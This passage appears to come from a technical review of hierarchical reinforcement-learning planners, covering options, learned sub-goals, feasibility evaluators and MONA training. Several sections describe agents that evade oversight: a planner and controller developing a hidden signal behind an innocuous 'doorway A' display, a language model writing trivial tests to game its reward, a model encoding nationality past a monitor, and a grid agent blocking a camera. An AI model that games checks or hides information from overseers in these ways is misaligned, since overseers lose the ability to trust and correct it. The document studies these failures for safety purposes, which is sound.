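The test used a four-room grid where one route crossed a frozen patch. Ordinary squares gave a reward of 0, and frozen squares gave a random reward that averaged 0 but was often far above or below it. Option-critic without the penalty used both routes about equally. With the penalty, the agent mostly took the route that avoided the frozen patch, and its returns varied less over 50 runs.

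The Atari results depended heavily on the weight. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best setting raised the average score from 2,285 to 2,711 and reduced the spread. In Q\*bert, a weight of 0.05 raised the score from 16,881 to 17,642 and almost halved the spread, but 0.15 cut the score to 1,478. Jain and colleagues report that agents with too high a weight explored too little.

This penalty discourages only unpredictability, which is one kind of danger. The robot's short cut through the stairwell reliably delivers the parcel on the tenth move, so its outcome has no variance and the penalty wouldn't discourage it. The penalty also applies only to the first state and option of an episode, and Jain and colleagues prove that it leaves the termination rule unchanged. It therefore can't stop options from shrinking. Jain and colleagues used a separate deliberation cost in their Atari agents.

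Nor does a penalty give a bound in the strict sense. Option-critic's training rule needs policies that choose moves at random with certain probabilities, and the policies that Bacon and colleagues used give every move at least a tiny chance. Beside the stairwell, every learned option might therefore step in. To get a bound from such options, an engineer would have to freeze them, make each one always take its likeliest move, and check all four from all 100 squares. (A shield would be simpler.)

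### How OptionZero builds an option

Option-critic doesn't need a planner that looks ahead. Huang and colleagues wanted learned options inside a search tree, and OptionZero adds them to MuZero.

In OptionZero, an option is a fixed list of primitive actions. To find it, start from the current state, take the most probable action, then the most probable action in the state that follows, and multiply the probabilities along the way. The list ends just before the product falls to 0.5 or less. Huang and colleagues call the result the dominant option. Suppose the robot is crossing a room and its policy favours north:

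| Action | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| North | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| North | 0.80 | 0.648 |
| North | 0.70 | 0.454 |

The dominant option is "north, north, north". Two sequences of the same length can't both have more than half the probability, so each state can have only one dominant option, however many sequences are possible.

Evaluating every state in the sequence would be slow, so a network predicts the whole list from the first state. For each position, it predicts the running product for the most likely next action and assigns the rest of the probability to a "stop" action. The list ends when "stop" is more likely or when it reaches a maximum length the engineer sets. In training, the network learns to repeat an option if the agent carried out exactly that list, and to stop if the agent did something else.

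Each node in the search tree keeps its branches for single actions. If the dominant option is longer than one step, the node gets an extra branch that jumps to the option's end, and the dynamics network predicts the hidden state at that point and the total reward in one calculation. The search first picks a single action by its PUCT score, as in MuZero. If that action is also the first step of the option, the search makes a second comparison to choose between taking one step and taking the whole option. In the robot's case, the option starts with a prior of 0.648, which leaves 0.252 for a single step north.

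After the search, the agent carries out whatever it has chosen, which may be one action or the whole list.

### The Atari results

Huang and colleagues trained OptionZero on 26 Atari games with maximum option lengths of 1, 3 and 6. With a maximum of 1 it is the same as MuZero. They scored each game on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human player 100%:

| Maximum option length | Mean score | Median score | Games better than with length 1 |
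|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 922.72% | 328.40% | – |
| 3 | 1054.30% | 391.69% | 20 |
| 6 | 1025.56% | 329.77% | 17 |

The mean rose from 922.72% to 1054.30%, a relative increase of about 14%. The paper gives the improvement as 131.58%, which is the difference in percentage points.

A few games with very high scores also have a large effect on the mean. With a maximum option length of 6, Up'n Down contributed about 60 points to the mean's net gain of 103, while the median hardly changed. The gain at a maximum length of 3 is more convincing because the median and the scores in most games also rose. In Bank Heist, scores fell as options got longer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the dynamics network poorly predicts the results of so many combinations of actions.

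### A deeper search with the same freedom

OptionZero adds its options to the primitive actions, so the options don't restrict the agent. Single actions made up 62% of the agent's choices when options could be up to 3 actions long, and 69% when they could be up to 6.

The search also reaches further ahead with options. The average depth of the tree rose from 14.52 steps with single actions to 24.92 with options of up to six actions. The extra depth probably helps the agent play well, but it gives a person more predicted steps to inspect.

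An option can bypass a restriction that checks only its first action. If the robot stands two squares west of the stairwell on a dry floor, its first step east is allowed, so a mask that checked only this step would also allow the option "east, east", which ends in the stairwell. The shield has to check every primitive action in the option.

OptionZero has only one dominant option in each state. Removing the single actions from the tree would leave the search with nothing to choose between, so it wouldn't turn OptionZero into a restricted planner.

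Huang and colleagues built OptionZero to improve performance and make no claim to limit behaviour, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the method. They do see some explanatory value in it. On a small grid, OptionZero learned to cover a route of at least 30 moves with four options, which makes the plan much shorter to read. In the game Hero, the agent used four options, totalling 24 actions, to land, plant a bomb by a wall, move clear of the blast and go through the gap while firing. Huang and colleagues suggest that similar combinations in a strategy game such as StarCraft could make play easier to explain and help people learn from it.

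They didn't test this with human readers, and the example from Hero is unusual. Only 4.6% of the options in that game combined different actions, and across all 26 games about 75% of options repeated a single action. "Up, up, up" is easy to read, and its purpose is obvious in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. From "north, north, north", a person would know the delivery robot's next three moves but not which doorway it was heading for.

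## When learned sub-goals cannot be reached

A person reading a robot's moves, "north, north, north", would learn more if the robot also displayed the doorway it was heading for. Where nobody has listed the doorways in advance, researchers train a generator, a neural network that takes the current state and proposes states for the agent to aim for. The planner then builds its route from these proposals.

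The generator learns from recorded runs, typically by taking a state from a run and learning to produce states like a later one from the same run. It can then propose states that the agent has never visited, which is useful in a new building, but some of these states are impossible to reach. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when planners use unreachable proposals, and train a second network to reject them.

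### How an unreachable sub-goal gets a high value

Let $D$ be the number of steps that the controller needs to get from state $s$ to sub-goal $g$, which is infinite if it never gets there. The agent gives up after $\tau$ steps. Zhao and colleagues write the value of aiming for $g$ as

$$U(s,g,\tau) = r(s,g,\tau) + \gamma^{\min(D,\tau)}\, V\left(s_{\min(D,\tau)}\right)$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward earned on the way and $s_{\min(D,\tau)}$ is the state in which the attempt ends.

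The formula is correct even for an unreachable sub-goal, because its last term is the value of the state where the agent ends up. But a planner must calculate that term before the agent moves. If it uses $V(g)$, the value of the sub-goal, the result is correct only if the agent reaches $g$. Zhao and colleagues list MuZero among the planners that assume the sub-goal will be reached, since its tree search treats every state it predicts as reachable.

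Suppose the delivery robot's generator proposes a nonexistent fifth doorway, five moves away, that opens straight into the delivery room. The value network has learned to give high values to places near the delivery point, so it gives this doorway 0.86, and the plan is worth $0.97^5 \times 0.86$, or 0.74. The real route through doorway A is worth 0.60, so the planner picks the route through the nonexistent doorway.

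The robot walks to the wall and pushes against it, giving up after 15 moves. If it is then 20 moves from delivering the parcel, the attempt's actual value was $0.97^{15} \times 0.97^{19}$, or about 0.36. If the next search proposes the same doorway, the robot repeats the attempt, and the battery is empty after four attempts.

More experience won't necessarily correct the mistake. If the robot overestimates the value of a real square, it can go there and discover the error, but it can never stand in the fifth doorway, so it never gets evidence against the value of 0.86.

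### Missing states and states that are out of reach

Some proposed sub-goals match no real state, and others are real states that the agent can't reach from where it is. To study both kinds, Zhao and colleagues built a small grid game, SwordShieldMonster, in which software can compute exactly which states are reachable. The agent has to cross a field of lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then reach a monster. Stepping into lava ends the episode, and so does meeting the monster without both items. The agent can't put down an item it has picked up.

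In this game, a picture of the grid with no agent in it matches no real state. Neither does a picture of the agent completely surrounded by lava. States that are real but out of reach depend on what the agent is carrying:

| Agent now has | Can still reach states with | Can no longer reach states with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither item | Neither, either or both | – |
| Sword only | Sword only, or both | Neither, or shield only |
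| Shield only | Shield only, or both | Neither, or sword only |
| Both items | Both | Neither, or only one |

In one example, the agent already has both items, but its plan for reaching the monster goes through a state in which it has neither. A person who saw only the planned positions would probably find nothing wrong with the plan.

The delivery robot's battery causes the same problem. Once the charge falls to 40 units, the robot can't reach "doorway A with 50 units left", although this is one of its 6,100 or so states. A designer can avoid this by defining each sub-goal as a set of states. Zhao and colleagues prove that the unreachable members of a set don't affect the probability of reaching it. The robot can therefore reach the sub-goal "doorway A with any charge" whenever it has enough charge to get there.

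### How bad proposals get into plans

In the main experiment, about 3% of the generator's proposals matched no real state, and about 5% were real states that the agent couldn't reach. The second figure was much higher when the training examples paired a state with any other state from the same run, because some of those states came earlier and the agent couldn't go back to them.

An error rate of 8% is more serious for a plan with several steps. If errors are independent, the share of five-step chains that contain at least one bad sub-goal is

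$$1 - 0.92^5 = 0.34$$

Real errors may cluster in fewer chains, since a generator that does badly in one room may produce several bad proposals there.

Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem with LEAP, a planner that searches for a complete chain of sub-goals. On a 12-by-12 grid, LEAP failed so often that they couldn't analyse the results. They switched to an 8-by-8 grid and allowed at most three sub-goals per chain.

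The search can make the chosen plan more likely to contain a bad sub-goal. LEAP starts with 512 chains and improves them over ten rounds by keeping the best and varying them. At the same error rate, about 22% of random three-step chains, or 113 of the 512, would contain a bad sub-goal. If the value of one of these chains is overestimated, the search will favour it, just as it favours routes whose difficulty it has underestimated.

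Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found direct evidence of this. Their agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target position, and they kept its controller fixed while they changed where the sub-goals came from. These are the success rates for goals 50 steps away, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the sub-goals | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the planner searches over single actions) | 52.7% |
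| True later states from recorded runs | 73.3% |
| Unrestricted search | 38.7% |
| Search restricted to behaviour close to the recordings | 48.7% |
| The same restricted search, run once at the start and then followed | 64.0% |

The controller could benefit from sub-goals, but only from good ones. The unrestricted search looked for a two-stage plan whose predicted end was as close as possible to the goal. According to the model, it succeeded, with a second-stage error of only 0.011, compared with 0.216 when the model predicted the results of recorded behaviour. At the first stage, however, the error was 0.347 instead of 0.081, and the plans began with a sub-goal the controller couldn't use.

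Restricting the search therefore improved performance and kept the plans closer to familiar behaviour. For goals 75 steps away, following the first plan to the end succeeded in 22.0% of attempts, compared with 32.7% for the restricted search with regular replanning.

Learned sub-goals can do much better than this. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm that generated its own sub-goals succeeded in 70% of trials at moving a cup and 60% at moving a box. It succeeded in 80% of trials on both tasks with sub-goals set by hand, and a planner without sub-goals never succeeded. For one floor with four doorways, writing the list by hand still takes less work. Klissarov and colleagues point out that an agent has to use a learned hierarchy for long enough to make up for the effort of finding it.

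### Learning what to reject

Zhao and colleagues add a network, the feasibility evaluator, that estimates how long the agent will take to reach a proposed sub-goal. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

where $D(s',g)$ is 0 if the agent has just reached $g$ and infinite if the episode has ended without reaching it. For doorway A, the estimates count backwards from the doorway: 1 from the next square, 2 from the one before, and so on. For the fifth doorway there is no zero to count from. If the estimate starts at 5 everywhere, an update raises it to 6, the next to 7, and it keeps rising.

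The evaluator gives a probability for each arrival time instead of a single number. In the experiments it had 16 bins, which cover arrival after 1 to 15 steps and one remaining category for anything longer. Adding up the bins gives the chance of arriving within any shorter limit. For the delivery robot, on a floor where it sometimes slips, the results might be:

| Proposed sub-goal | Within 5 moves | Within 10 moves | Within 15 moves | Later or never |
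|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway A | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The fifth doorway | 0% | 1% | 2% | 98% |
| The delivery point, 18 moves away | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With so few bins, the evaluator can't distinguish a distant sub-goal from an impossible one, as the last row shows. To tell them apart, the designer needs more bins or shorter legs.

The training examples matter as much as the update rule. Agents that pursue sub-goals commonly learn by hindsight relabelling, a technique from 2017. If the robot sets out for doorway A but ends up at D, training also stores the run as a successful attempt to reach D. This makes use of a failed run, but every relabelled sub-goal is a place the agent has been. An evaluator trained only on such examples would learn little about places the agent can't reach.

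Zhao and colleagues therefore mix three sources of training examples. Half use sub-goals from the same run, including earlier states. A quarter use states from other runs of the same task. Suppose the agent found the sword first in one run and the shield first in another. Pairing a state from the first run with one from the second teaches the evaluator that an agent holding only the sword can't reach a state where it holds only the shield. The remaining quarter use the generator's own proposals, the only source that includes states that don't exist.

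How the agent uses the estimates depends on how it plans. Skipper, an earlier planner by some of the same researchers, joins its candidate sub-goals into a graph and looks for the best path, so the evaluator can remove links to unreachable ones. In LEAP, a chain with an unreachable sub-goal is estimated to be very long, so the planner favours other chains. Dyna updates its value estimates using next states generated by a model, rather than choosing sub-goals. With the evaluator, it skips an update if the estimated chance of reaching the generated state in one step is below 5%.

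### What the evaluator achieved

For the main test, Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper for 1.5 million steps on 50 versions of the sword game, and repeated this with 20 random seeds. They then tested it on 80 new versions, some with more lava and some with less. The agent started each test as far as possible from the monster and without either item.

With the evaluator, Skipper judged both kinds of unreachable sub-goal more accurately, aimed for them less often and did better on the new versions. LEAP also chose fewer unreachable sub-goals and did better on new tasks. Dyna's value estimates became more accurate, and it did better on its training tasks. The researchers report these effects as curves with 95% confidence intervals rather than as percentages, so it is easier to see that the evaluator helped than by how much.

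The benefit also depended on the planner. In a second game, the agent starts with both items, so the only unreachable proposals are states that don't exist. LEAP gained more from the evaluator in this game than in the sword game. Skipper already did well in the second game without the evaluator, probably because it keeps several candidates and can try another if one fails, while a single bad sub-goal ruins a LEAP chain.

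Skipper already estimated how reachable each sub-goal was before it had the evaluator, so such an estimate is not enough if it comes from unsuitable examples. The best mixture of examples also varied between agents. In the sword game, Skipper did best when the mixture had no generated proposals, and LEAP did best when it had no examples from other runs. The three-way mixture is a compromise for designers who don't know which type of error to expect.

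Some support comes from robotics. *Dream What I Can* (2026) describes a system that chooses sub-goals for a robot arm by how reachable, useful and well spaced they are. Without the reachability estimate, the system performed about as well as a policy that acts without planning.

The evaluator is also a learned network, so it can accept bad proposals and reject good ones. If it catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, about 0.9% of the accepted proposals are bad, and the share of five-step chains containing one falls from 34% to about 4.5%. The 4.5% figure is not a bound, because both error rates may be higher in an unfamiliar building. Wrong rejections can also do harm by pushing the planner towards a riskier alternative.

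Zhao (2025) acknowledges in his thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, that the experiments used only grid worlds and that he would like to test the evaluator on more complex tasks. The method needs a test for whether the agent has reached a sub-goal. On a grid, software can compare two states, but camera images almost never match exactly. The researchers built an approximate test for Dreamer, a planner that works from images, but lacked the computing power to produce results.

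The evaluator also does not check whether a sub-goal is allowed. Even a perfect evaluator would accept the forbidden stairwell, because it is easy to reach. A shield or a fixed list of permitted sub-goals has to enforce the ban.

### A controller that changes while the planner learns

Whether the agent can reach a sub-goal depends on its controller, which often learns at the same time as the planner. Early in training, the robot might fail every time it tries to go through doorway A. Later it might succeed every time, but a planner that still learns from the old attempts may keep avoiding the doorway.

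*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed an influential remedy, HIRO, which keeps the record of what the agent did but changes the sub-goal attached to it. Suppose the planner once set a sub-goal two squares north, and the untrained controller went three squares east. The record links a northern sub-goal to an eastward move, which is no longer accurate now that the controller has changed. HIRO looks for a sub-goal that would make the present controller repeat the recorded moves, which in this case is likely to be "three squares east".

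HIRO tries ten candidates: the original sub-goal, the change in position that really occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the one with the smallest value of

$$\sum_i \left\lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde{g}_i) \right\rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ is the recorded action in state $s_i$ and $\mu(s_i,\tilde{g}_i)$ is the action that the present controller would take there if it had the candidate sub-goal. The best candidate may still be a poor match. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) adds that the present controller won't reproduce the old actions exactly, so it may never pass through the recorded states, and the differences build up from step to step.

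Hindsight relabelling can also hide failures from the planner. Suppose the robot heads for the fifth doorway and stops at the wall. If training relabels the square by the wall as the sub-goal, the attempt counts as a success, and the planner doesn't learn to avoid the doorway. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strict Subgoal Execution* that this leads planners to keep wasting decisions on sub-goals that don't work.

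The planner gets credit for a sub-goal only if the agent reaches it. After a failure, training records a return of zero and treats the episode as over, so the failed sub-goal gets no credit for later rewards. Training separately credits the last waypoint the agent reached. The planner also increases the penalty on connections where the controller often fails.

The drawback is that the agent learns to avoid places where it once failed, even if its controller has since improved. Hwang and colleagues compensate with an exploration policy that aims for a rarely visited area a third of the time. If a robot must stay out of certain areas, these exploratory sub-goals would need the same restrictions as its other sub-goals.

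An engineer can remove this difficulty by finishing the controller first and then freezing it. Freezing doesn't guarantee good sub-goals, since Caselli and colleagues froze their controller and the unrestricted search still chose bad ones. If the controller later learns more, the engineer has to test the evaluator again, because its arrival times apply to the earlier version of the controller.

### Putting single moves back into the search

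A planner that rejects bad sub-goals still depends on the generator to propose good ones. If the generator never proposes the doorway that a robot needs to go through, the planner may find no route although one exists. Searches over learned sub-goals are usually incomplete, meaning that they aren't guaranteed to find a solution when there is one.

Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin (2023), in *Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees*, fix this by adding every primitive action to the search beside the proposed sub-goals. Their method, HIPS-ε, gives the primitive actions a share $\varepsilon$ of the search probability at each node and the sub-goals the rest. A solution made of $N$ single moves then has a probability of

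$$\varepsilon^{N} \prod_{i=0}^{N-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $\pi$ is a learned policy over single moves. If $\pi$ gives each of those moves some probability, the product is above zero and the search will eventually find a solution, even if the generator is useless. The method assumes that actions have fixed, known effects, as in Sokoban and sliding-tile puzzles.

Eventually finding a solution can still take a very long time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a policy that gives each correct move a probability of 0.5, a gap of two single moves between good sub-goals multiplies the route's probability by $0.05^2$, or 1 in 400. An 18-move route made entirely of single moves has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-24}$. The method is therefore much better at filling small gaps than at replacing a bad generator. Kujanpää and colleagues report that adding single moves can even speed up the search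 on problems that sub-goals alone could solve.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the sub-goals no longer restrict the planner, just as options don't when the primitive actions stay available. A designer can keep the stairwell ban by adding only the moves that a shield allows. The search can still build every permitted sequence of moves, so it will find a permitted route if there is one.

### When the planner has nothing left to try

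Sometimes the evaluator rejects everything the generator proposes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent can then generate new proposals or explore more at random.

Generating a few new proposals takes little computation, but continuing for long is unlikely to help. An evaluator with the error rates in the earlier example rejects about 12% of proposals. If the rejections were independent, ten in a row would occur about once in two billion times. Such a run almost certainly has a single cause, such as a blocked route or a place unlike anything in training, and an eleventh proposal will probably fail for the same reason.

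Random exploration makes sense in a simulator, where the agent needs new experience and can do no damage. In a working robot, it may undo the bound on behaviour. A robot that is safe only because its planner chooses approved sub-goals with tested routes between them loses that protection when it moves at random. If it is two squares west of the stairwell, it has a 1 in 16 chance of being in the stairwell after two random moves. The robot also falls back on random moves in the situations where its learned components are least reliable, and every wasted move uses battery, which puts more sub-goals out of reach.

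The designer should therefore choose a safe fallback in advance, as with a shield that runs out of safe actions. The delivery robot could first try the doorways a person has named, using route legs engineers have tested. If none of those works, it could search over the single moves the shield allows. If it still has no plan, it should use its reserve of charge to get clear of any doorway, then stop and call for help.

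The robot's call for help should include which sub-goal it cannot reach and why. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes software that checks a chain of waypoints when no plan exists and reports the first unreachable one. That software uses a known model, whereas a robot that relied on a learned evaluator could report the wrong waypoint. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, annotators mark whether the agent can still complete its current sub-goal, and the reasons for a "no" include a missing file or an unmet precondition. If the robot reported "doorway A is closed", someone would know to open the door, while if it reported "no such doorway", an engineer would know to check the generator.

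## Checking that the stated sub-goal describes the behaviour

A robot that displays "doorway A" may be heading for the stairwell, even if it could reach doorway A. The feasibility evaluator would accept the sub-goal because it estimates only whether the agent can get there. The mismatch may arise because the planner gives the controller a list of numbers that the display translates badly, or because the controller also responds to something the reader isn't looking at, such as the address on the parcel.

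### Goals made of numbers

Klissarov and colleagues trace one family of methods for setting sub-goals to feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993. In these methods, a manager sets goals and a worker learns to achieve them. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues built both parts from neural networks in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their manager converts the screen of a video game into a list of numbers whose meanings nobody specifies. Each goal is a direction in which that list should change over the next ten steps.

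The simplest way to train such a system would be to adjust the whole network to raise the game score. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that the goals would then lose their meaning and become just another internal signal. They therefore train the manager separately. If a stretch of play goes better than expected, training turns the goal towards the direction in which the agent really moved, and if it goes worse, away from it. The worker earns an extra reward for following the goals:

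$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the list of numbers at step $t$, $g_{t-i}$ is the goal set $i$ steps earlier, and $c$ is 10. The cosine is 1 if the agent moved exactly in the goal's direction and −1 if it moved in exactly the opposite direction.

The worker can then interpret the goals, although a person still can't. The worker is also rewarded for the game score, so it can gain reward by departing from its goal. When the researchers removed the score and left only the reward for following goals, the agent performed worse.

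"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" tested in two ways whether the goals that its manager module sets for its worker module are meaningful. The first test, in the opening room of Montezuma's Revenge, took the goal at each step and found the later frame that matched it best. A few frames came up repeatedly, including ones at the ladder and the key. Some frame has to match best even if the goal is meaningless, so only the repetition counts as evidence. In a more direct test, in the submarine game Seaquest, the worker received one of the manager's recorded goals for a whole episode. Different goals sent the submarine to different areas, and one made it swim up for air. The goals evidently influenced the behaviour, but a person had to watch the result to find out what each one meant.

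### Goals as pictures

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, Director, whose goals people can view as images. Director learns a model that compresses each camera image into 1,024 numbers and can turn those numbers back into an image. Every eight steps, the manager picks a short code, and a second network expands it into 1,024 numbers for the worker to aim at. The same model can turn these numbers into an image of the goal.

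In one maze, a four-legged robot had to find an object using only a first-person camera and joint sensors. The goal pictures showed a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the object, then the brown wall behind it, and the robot went to each in turn. Director learned to solve all four mazes, while the agents without a hierarchy failed on the larger ones. Its worker was rewarded only for matching the goal, not for the task, so it had less incentive to depart from its goal than the worker in the feudal network. Withholding task reward again reduced performance, and Director fell somewhat short of the best single-level agent on standard tasks until its worker received some task reward too.

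A picture can still leave out part of the goal. In a walking task, the images showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues point out that the underlying numbers can also contain speeds, which a still image can't show, and they think the manager's goal probably included a high speed. Similarly, a picture of doorway A wouldn't show how much charge the delivery robot should have left when it gets there.

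The goal image can also show too much. In Crafter, a survival game, the goals mostly concerned the inventory at the bottom of the screen, and the landscape was less important. Someone who took the whole image literally would expect the agent to go to the place shown, even though that place didn't matter. Hafner and colleagues suggest letting the manager mark which parts of a goal matter.

Sub-goals can also mislead a reader because the manager often picks goals more than eight steps away and replaces them before the worker arrives. A picture of doorway A may therefore mean only "go that way for now".

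### How two steps can develop a private signal

Director's code consists of eight choices with eight options each, which gives $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, codes. The delivery robot has four doorways. If it used codes like these, many of them might produce a picture that anyone would call "doorway A", and the display would not distinguish them.

Suppose the planner can tell whether the stairwell is clear and the controller can't. An overseer penalises the planner if the display ever shows the stairwell, and there is no shield. Delivering through the stairwell is worth 0.76, taking the doorway route is worth 0.60, and turning back from a blocked stairwell is worth 0.50. The stairwell is clear half the time. The planner has two codes that both appear as "doorway A".

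| What the controller does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always takes the doorway route | 0.60 |
| Always tries the stairwell | 0.63 |
| Tries the stairwell only after the second code | 0.68 |

The last row is possible only if the planner sends the second code when the stairwell is clear. If training adjusts both parts to increase the delivery reward, it reinforces any accidental step towards this pattern. The controller might at first use the stairwell slightly more often after the second code. This increases the reward on clear days, so the planner learns to send that code a little more often on those days. Responding to the code then increases the reward further, so the controller learns to respond more strongly. This can happen without either part intending to deceive the overseer, who sees "doorway A" every time.

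Penalising suspicious displays doesn't remove the incentive. It only favours signals that the overseer doesn't recognise.

### Rewarding each step on the overseer's judgement

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that removes the incentive by cutting the link between the final reward and the earlier step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

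$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards that actually follow. In the robot's case, the planner would get credit for "doorway A" according to how sensible the overseer thought it was, and the delivery itself would add nothing. Both codes look the same to the overseer and earn the same approval, so the planner has no reason to learn when to use which.

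Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but didn't check how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct and trivial. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but it did worse on a separate set of good tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so its starting point was artificial.)

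The second environment is closest to the robot with two codes. The model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

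$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

With ordinary training, the model exceeded this ceiling, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The wording of its summaries had come to vary with nationality in ways that the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's reward fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

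The monitor does not seem to have taught the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned more reward for mentioning nationality. It still passed nationality on without mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began. The shared final reward was enough to produce the signal.

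The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn extra reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the final figures from the published data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9% of cases.

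### What the overseer has to recognise

MONA depends on how the overseer judges each step. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The overseer has to approve a step based on whether it looks sensible beforehand, because measuring anything the step led to can bring the incentive back.

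The drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good steps that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. Suppose crowds sometimes block doorway B and reduce the value of the route through A from 0.60 to 0.40, while the route through D is still worth 0.47. If the planner can detect the crowds but the overseer judges by the map, MONA still trains the planner to go through A.

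Learned overseers may further reduce how often the agent does its task. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera grid with classifiers trained on examples. In his best run, the agent never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most of his settings only once. He acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

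MONA also doesn't prevent a misleading step that earns approval on its own. If the overseer prefers a picture of doorway A to an honest one, the planner can still learn to show it. Farquhar and colleagues propose the method for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for present systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

### Search inside the controller

The controller may do some planning of its own even if the planner reports its sub-goals accurately. Removing the stairwell from the planner's tree, or from the alternatives at a program's choice points, does not change which routes a trained controller evaluates internally. Until recently, researchers had to infer such planning from behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for it inside a network that played Sokoban.

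The network had no search tree and no separate model of the game. It ran the same three layers three times before each move, and each layer stored 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from those numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer for both. After training on 3,000 episodes, the probes did far better on new episodes than similar probes that had only the visible board.

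When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those steps, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan before acting on it.

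A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the agent's internal numbers changed its route. They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by either. The agent normally took the short route. They altered its internal numbers so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first step of the long route read as planned. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

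| Layer | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: untrained | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained results varied greatly between attempts, but the difference in the third layer is hard to explain unless the network acts on the plan that the probes decode.

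In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network of the same design and identified 59 channels, or sets of stored numbers covering the whole board, that held its plan of future moves. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. They also found weights that extend a route by one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, the same weights carry a negative signal back along it, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge. Four more networks, trained separately, had similar structures.

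All of this evidence comes from a grid puzzle played by networks whose internal layout matches the grid. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. A controller that only has to cross a room may not need to plan.

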